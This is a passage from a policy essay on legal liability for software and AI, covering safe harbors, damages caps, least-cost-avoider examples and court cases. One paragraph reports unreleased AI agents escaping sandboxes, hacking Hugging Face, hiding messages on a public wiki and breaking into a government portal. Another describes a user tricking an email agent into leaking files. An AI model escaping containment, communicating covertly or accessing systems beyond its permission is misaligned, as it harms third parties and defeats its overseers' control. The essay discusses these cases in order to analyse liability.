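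The states have also moved first on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues that courts will keep developing liability for the design of AI systems even as President Trump challenges state AI regulation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases in October 2026. Rosenzweig had expected private claims and new state laws more than suits by state officials. He did foresee the next argument, over whether federal law should override the states.

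### How a safe harbor can fail

Jaffer opposed liability but agreed that any liability law should include a safe harbor, and he wanted the protection to be "bulletproof". He had worked in the House on an early version of a 2015 law protecting companies that shared information about cyber threats. Congress narrowed the protection before passing the law, and he thought this made companies less likely to use it.

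Rosenzweig worried more about what companies would have to do to qualify. He said cybersecurity practice changes by the week or month, and secure software development perhaps every one to six months. If the safe harbor rests on a three-year-old document, a company can omit a newer precaution and still be immune. In the earlier example, if the $50,000 of testing became standard practice after the government wrote the document, a company could skip it, owe nothing and leave its victims with $200,000 of expected losses. Jaffer took this as a reason to keep the government out, while Rosenzweig took it as a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But with the safe harbor, the liability system would also adapt slowly, as regulation does.

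It also removes judges' long-standing power to find a common industry practice negligent. The Atlantic Council cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A safe harbor based on industry practice would have protected the owners.

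A company can also comply on paper and still be insecure. Strayer, the moderator, warned against turning security into a box-ticking exercise, and the Atlantic Council points out that Microsoft has suffered severe incidents despite its published commitment to secure development. The bank that Patco sued had bought a good system and run it badly, so a safe harbor based only on what the bank had bought would have protected it. Rosenzweig called for "verified compliance" in his 2018 testimony, but that leaves open who would verify it. Only four of the 123 writings in the Atlantic Council's review mentioned self-certification, and none endorsed it. The few that discussed outside audits disagreed about them.

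Adding a minimum standard is one way to reduce the damage. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey proposes a floor of specific rules about the product, along with a safe harbor based on how the company develops its software. He finds no existing framework definitive enough to use as it stands. A Lawfare article calls a similar floor an "inverse safe harbor", a list of worst practices that automatically create liability, such as shipping a program with a built-in administrator password that nobody can change. Ordinary reasonable care could cover everything between the floor and the safe harbor.

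A list of worst practices should also age better than a safe harbor. An unchangeable password will still be a bad idea in three years. A victim can still sue for negligence if the list misses a new mistake, but has no claim if a safe harbor misses a new precaution.

### How much a liable company should pay

Proposals for software liability mostly try to define good and bad conduct. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, argues that they also need a rule for the size of damages, because some companies will fall outside any worthwhile safe harbor and a single mistake could bankrupt them.

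Every customer runs the same code, so one bad update can hit millions of machines at once. The losses spread to people the developer has never dealt with, as they did when CrowdStrike's update grounded flights. And bankrupting the developer could make everyone less safe, because four companies hold more than half the market for CrowdStrike's kind of security software.

The obvious remedy is to cap a developer's liability. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body set up by Congress, proposed a cap of 15% of the developer's annual revenue. Musser points out that the proposal did not specify whether the cap applied to each lawsuit or to all of them together. If it applied to each lawsuit, 425 large companies could each recover up to 15%, for a total of 6,375% of revenue. If it applied to all of them together, the first victims to win would take the money, so everyone would rush to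 sue.

A low cap would also weaken the incentive to take care. In the earlier example, capping liability for the $5 million loss at $1 million would reduce the maker's expected damages to $40,000 a year if it skipped the testing. Since the testing costs $50,000, the maker would skip it.

Musser also considers letting only a company's own customers sue. New York's highest court applied that rule after a blackout, when it dismissed a claim against the utility Con Edison by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs. The tenant's landlord, not the tenant, had the contract with Con Edison. Such a rule would keep damages manageable, but it would prevent East Coast drivers from suing, and their losses were Rosenzweig's main argument for making Colonial liable.

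Musser also suggests an option that would exclude fewer victims. A developer facing ruinous claims could convert them into a single class action that no victim may leave, and a court would divide among them a fund equal to a set percentage of the developer's annual profits. Musser would set the percentage high enough that developers would rarely use the option.

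## Applying the approach to AI developers, deployers and users

Rosenzweig has said little about who should pay when AI causes harm. His fullest remarks, in the 2023 Federalist Society debate, were about companies that build products on someone else's model. He did not say what the companies that make the models owe, so his view on that can only be inferred from his argument about software.

### What Rosenzweig has said about AI

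AI came up when Jaffer asked how a firm with a handful of programmers could spot Russian agents in an open-source library. Rosenzweig called that a red herring and described a different small firm, whose four founders build a product on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 was a "known hallucinator", meaning it sometimes presented false statements as fact. He said the founders were not being responsible if they did not account for that.

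Jaffer replied that everyone knew GPT-4 hallucinated and that hundreds of thousands of people were building on it. If the law made them liable, they would call their lawyers and stop building. Rosenzweig said the answer was easy, because a firm could tell people that its product included GPT-4, which sometimes hallucinated. Jaffer accepted this at once, calling it "just a standard shrink wrap disclaimer". Rosenzweig said the notice would have to be more prominent than that, but did not elaborate.

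Rosenzweig conceded a lot in that exchange. His main complaint about software was that companies escape liability through terms their customers accept, and a warning label could become another such term. A warning helps when the reader can easily act on it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents can look each one up in a few minutes, but a patient whose clinic uses the same model to summarise medical records may never see the warning and could not check the summary anyway. Strayer, the moderator, came closer to an ordinary reasonable-care standard when he said the right precautions depend on the use and what is at stake.

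Rosenzweig also seemed to want more than a warning label. He pressed Jaffer on whether a reasonable person would use ChatGPT without accounting for its hallucinations, and said that the reasonable AI innovators he knew would not use it "for all the tea in China". Jaffer thought using it was perfectly reasonable. If the innovators Rosenzweig knew had set the legal standard, nearly everyone building on ChatGPT in 2023 would have been negligent, even with a warning.

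His other comments on AI have less to do with liability. He mentioned liability for Tesla's self-driving cars to make a point about innovation, and did not say who should pay after a crash. He expected AI regulation to arrive "far too early in the developmental cycle" because AI was already doing too much harm in public. Jaffer agreed about the timing but attributed it to fear. Lawfare's *Debating AI Regulation*, the notes to a 2023 podcast episode, records that Rosenzweig pointed to promising OpenAI research on reducing hallucinations. That research is relevant to who can prevent the harm most cheaply, because a developer that makes its model more accurate improves it for every deployer.

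In *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Rosenzweig (2022) described researchers who normally used AI to find safe new drugs, but reversed the goal and had it look for poisons. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be deadlier, although the training data contained no nerve agents. (Rosenzweig explains the toxicity measure, LD50, backwards. It is the dose that kills half of those exposed, so a lower figure means a stronger poison.) He considered technology neutral, but worried that technologists would press ahead before "human systems of control and ethical assessment catch up".

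The post describes a case that any liability rule for AI would have to handle, though it does not discuss liability itself. The threat of damages will not deter someone who is planning a chemical attack, and the attacker could never pay the victims. Liability can help prevent such an attack only if it falls on a developer or deployer that could have refused to help.

### The leaked records

To extend the railroad argument to AI, suppose a number of accounting firms use the same AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agent answers the firms' email and sometimes attaches one client's tax records to a message to another client. The developer can prevent this by retraining the model for $3 million. Each firm, as a deployer, can prevent it for $10,000 by adding a filter that checks outgoing attachments. Assume that both fixes work equally well and cost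 less than the leaks they prevent.

Filters cost $10,000 per firm and retraining the model costs $3 million, so the two fixes cost the same at 300 firms. With 100 firms, the filters cost $1 million in total, and the firms are the least-cost avoiders. With 1,000 firms, the filters cost $10 million, so the developer should retrain the model instead.

As with the farmers, the result depends on which firms are counted. If 1,000 firms use the agent but only 200 let it handle client records, the filters cost $2 million and the firms are still the cheaper avoiders. The costs also have to cover the same period. If the developer releases two models a year and has to spend the $3 million on each, while a filter lasts a year, the threshold doubles to 600 firms.

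The developer's fix may have a further cost that does not appear in its accounts. Retraining a model to treat attachments more cautiously affects every customer, including those who have no confidential records. If 2,000 such customers each lose $500 worth of convenience, retraining costs $4 million in total, and the threshold rises from 300 firms to 400. AI developers face this kind of trade-off all the time, unlike a railroad installing spark arrestors, which do not make its trains less useful to passengers.

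Now suppose the fault shows up only in the developer's internal tests, and the firms have no reason to suspect it. A firm will not buy a filter against a leak it does not know about, so only the developer can act, however few firms there are. Retraining the model still might not be worthwhile. If each firm and its clients can expect to lose $40,000, the total for 20 firms is $800,000, well under the $3 million cost of retraining. Retraining is worth that cost only if there are more than 75 firms.

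But the developer could warn the firms about the fault. If investigating it and sending the warning costs $50,000, and all 20 firms then buy the filter, the total cost is $250,000 and it prevents $800,000 of losses. Under a negligence rule, the developer could reasonably decline to retrain the model, but it would be negligent if it didn't warn the firms. Rosenzweig's disclosure rule works well here because the firms can act on the warning.

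A user might also cause the leak. Suppose a client logs in to the firm's portal and tricks the agent into sending a rival's tax return. The client could have prevented the harm simply by behaving honestly, and should be liable. But the client may have used a false name or have no money, and the firm could have stopped the trick by giving the agent access to only one client's files at a time. Rosenzweig blamed Colonial Pipeline for poor security even though criminals had attacked it. By the same reasoning, the accounting firm should pay if it skipped a precaution worth taking.

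Pearson (2026) proposes shielding the end users of AI from negligence claims, arguing that the models are too complex and unpredictable for existing ways of assigning liability to work well. That fits Rosenzweig's view that the consumer clearly isn't the least-cost avoider, but it fits less well when the user is a professional. An accountant who causes a leak by forwarding an AI-written email without opening the attachment could have prevented it in ten seconds. In that case the accountant is the least-cost avoider, and the shield would still protect them.

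### Where AI differs from software

The software flaws that Rosenzweig listed in 2023 were already public, and according to Jaffer most had fixes. An AI developer, however, may not know what a model will do until after training it, or until customers start using it. Rosenzweig's own AI example doesn't raise this difficulty, because anyone building on GPT-4 in 2023 had heard about hallucinations.

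The approach is harder to apply to more recent incidents. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes several in which unreleased models broke out of their developers' sandboxes (closed test environments). A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also used a German wiki as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal.

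The developer is clearly the least-cost avoider there, because the models that escaped were unreleased and had no deployers, so only the developer could have contained them. Under negligence, it is harder to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the broad kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A developer could see that agents able to hack need secure containment without predicting the German wiki. Each published incident also makes it harder for later developers to argue that they could not have foreseen a similar one.

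The victims were in different legal positions because the ChatGPT users had accepted OpenAI's terms, while Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents attack it. A law against disclaimers might help the users, but Hugging Face would need a tort claim that covers the cost of investigating and repairing a breach. In that respect, Hugging Face is more like the drivers in the Colonial case than like a software buyer.

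Agents also change what a deployer can do to prevent harm. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) analyses them as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party delegates work to another. Colonial needed to keep its software up to date, but a firm that delegates its email to an AI agent also has to decide which files the agent can open and which messages need a person's approval.

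Comparing AI agents to human agents could lead to a stricter rule than Rosenzweig wanted. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer hired and supervised that person well. If courts treated AI agents like employees, the accounting firm would be liable to its clients for a leak even though it had bought the filter and checked that it worked. Under Rosenzweig's reasonable-care standard, the firm would not be liable.

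A single lawsuit may also give a court a misleading view of the costs. In a *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) said that existing liability law would handle some AI harms well, but warned that it could produce inconsistent results, penalize the wrong actors and leave victims unpaid. He noted that courts are limited to the cases in front of them. Suppose one client sues one accounting firm, which blames the developer of its AI agent. The court would compare a $10,000 filter with a $3 million retraining, and the filter would look like the obvious precaution. It would look the same if 1,000 firms used the agent, even though their filters would cost $10 million in total and retraining would save $7 million. To discover this, the court would need evidence about hundreds of firms that are not in the case.

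### Strict liability, negligence or product liability

Weil would avoid much of this inquiry by making the developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, strictly liable. He would extend the rule for blasting, which covers uncommon activities that remain "abnormally dangerous" even when done carefully. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he argues that liability law can adapt to AI without new legislation.

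Weil's category of abnormally dangerous activities fits the Hugging Face attack better than the leaked tax records. Few companies train models that can break into other companies, and even careful companies may lose control of them. An email agent that sometimes attaches the wrong file is a more ordinary hazard and is hard to describe as abnormally dangerous.

Even for the email agent, though, strict liability for the developer has an advantage that the railroad example does not show. If there were only 100 accounting firms, filters would be cheaper than retraining, and a strictly liable developer could use them instead of spending $3 million to retrain the agent. It already has a contract with every firm, so it could require the filter as a condition of using the agent, or pay $1 million for the filters itself. If there were 1,000 firms, retraining would be cheaper, but if the law made the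 firms liable, each would have to persuade the developer to act, and Rosenzweig thought software makers had little reason to negotiate with any one customer. A court that cannot tell whether there are more or fewer than 300 firms therefore does less damage by holding the developer liable. The developer would still have to check that the firms kept the filters running, and the firms would have less reason to keep them running if someone else paid for every leak.

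Ramakrishnan is closer to Rosenzweig. He thinks negligence is flexible enough for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, and better than strict liability at counting benefits to outsiders. In the accounting example, a court applying negligence could count the $1 million of convenience that other customers would lose if the developer retrained the model. A strictly liable developer would count that loss only to the extent that it led those customers to pay less or leave.

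Negligence is hard to prove because a client whose tax records have leaked, for example, does not know what tests the developer ran or skipped. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for focusing on product defects because developers' practices are often opaque. The client would then have to show what was wrong with the agent, but not what happened inside the company.

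Product liability also has a malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from a failure that ordinarily would not happen without one. The doctrine suits an AI agent less well than a car like the Henningsens', whose steering failed ten days after delivery. The cause of a leak could be the model, the firm's settings or something a user typed, and even a well-built model makes some mistakes. For a design defect, many states also require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. That would again raise the question of whether the $3 million retraining was worth the money.

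Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* gives critics of all three approaches a better argument about innovation than Jaffer's remarks on Europe do. It argues that successful new technologies have often had limited exposure to lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, cell phone towers and social media. Software has also largely escaped liability, though according to the article AI may end that. Rosenzweig would presumably answer with his own list, from the steam engine to Tesla. Both lists are weak evidence because they include only technologies that succeeded. When the law waives liability, the victim or the taxpayer usually pays for the harm.

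### What courts and Congress have done

Courts have so far found it easier to hold deployers responsible than developers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* reports that the tribunal considered Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The ruling fits Rosenzweig's emphasis on implementers, since the airline knew its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them.

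However, the case is a modest precedent. It is a Canadian case about a $483 refund, and Air Canada put up little defence. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, an airline in that position might have brought the AI's developer into the case. The litigator Meghan Bridges told the magazine that the "big unanswered question" was whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer it has no contract with. American courts dealt with that question for cars in 1916, but mainly for physical injuries.

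Rosenzweig's idea that disclosure might be enough has succeeded once in court, when a Georgia court ruled for the defence in a defamation case over an AI hallucination. The court reasoned that, because the system warned of possible errors, people would not take its output as a statement of fact. Law, disrupted's *Defamation and AI* suggests that this reasoning may not survive an appeal. In April 2024, before the ruling, Stewart Baker, host of The Cyberlaw Podcast, on which Rosenzweig has often appeared, was sceptical that hallucinations would lead to liability for defamation.

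The ruling makes more sense for defamation than it would for the leaked records. A false statement harms someone's reputation only if other people believe it, so warning readers can reduce the harm. A warning that the agent sometimes sends the wrong file doesn't help the client whose tax return has already gone to a competitor.

Product liability claims have also made progress. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability* describes federal courts as rejecting the traditional view that software is not a product, but *Garcia* was a trial judge's decision early in the case and does not bind other courts.

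The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court for harm those systems cause. As introduced in 2025, it put most of the responsibility on developers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

That division would work for the accounting firms when there are 1,000 of them and retraining is the cheaper fix. With 100 firms, it could miss the least-cost avoider. A firm that installed the agent unchanged and never bought the $10,000 filter would not have modified or misused the system, so its clients would have to sue it under state law. Colonial Pipeline would have had much the same defence.
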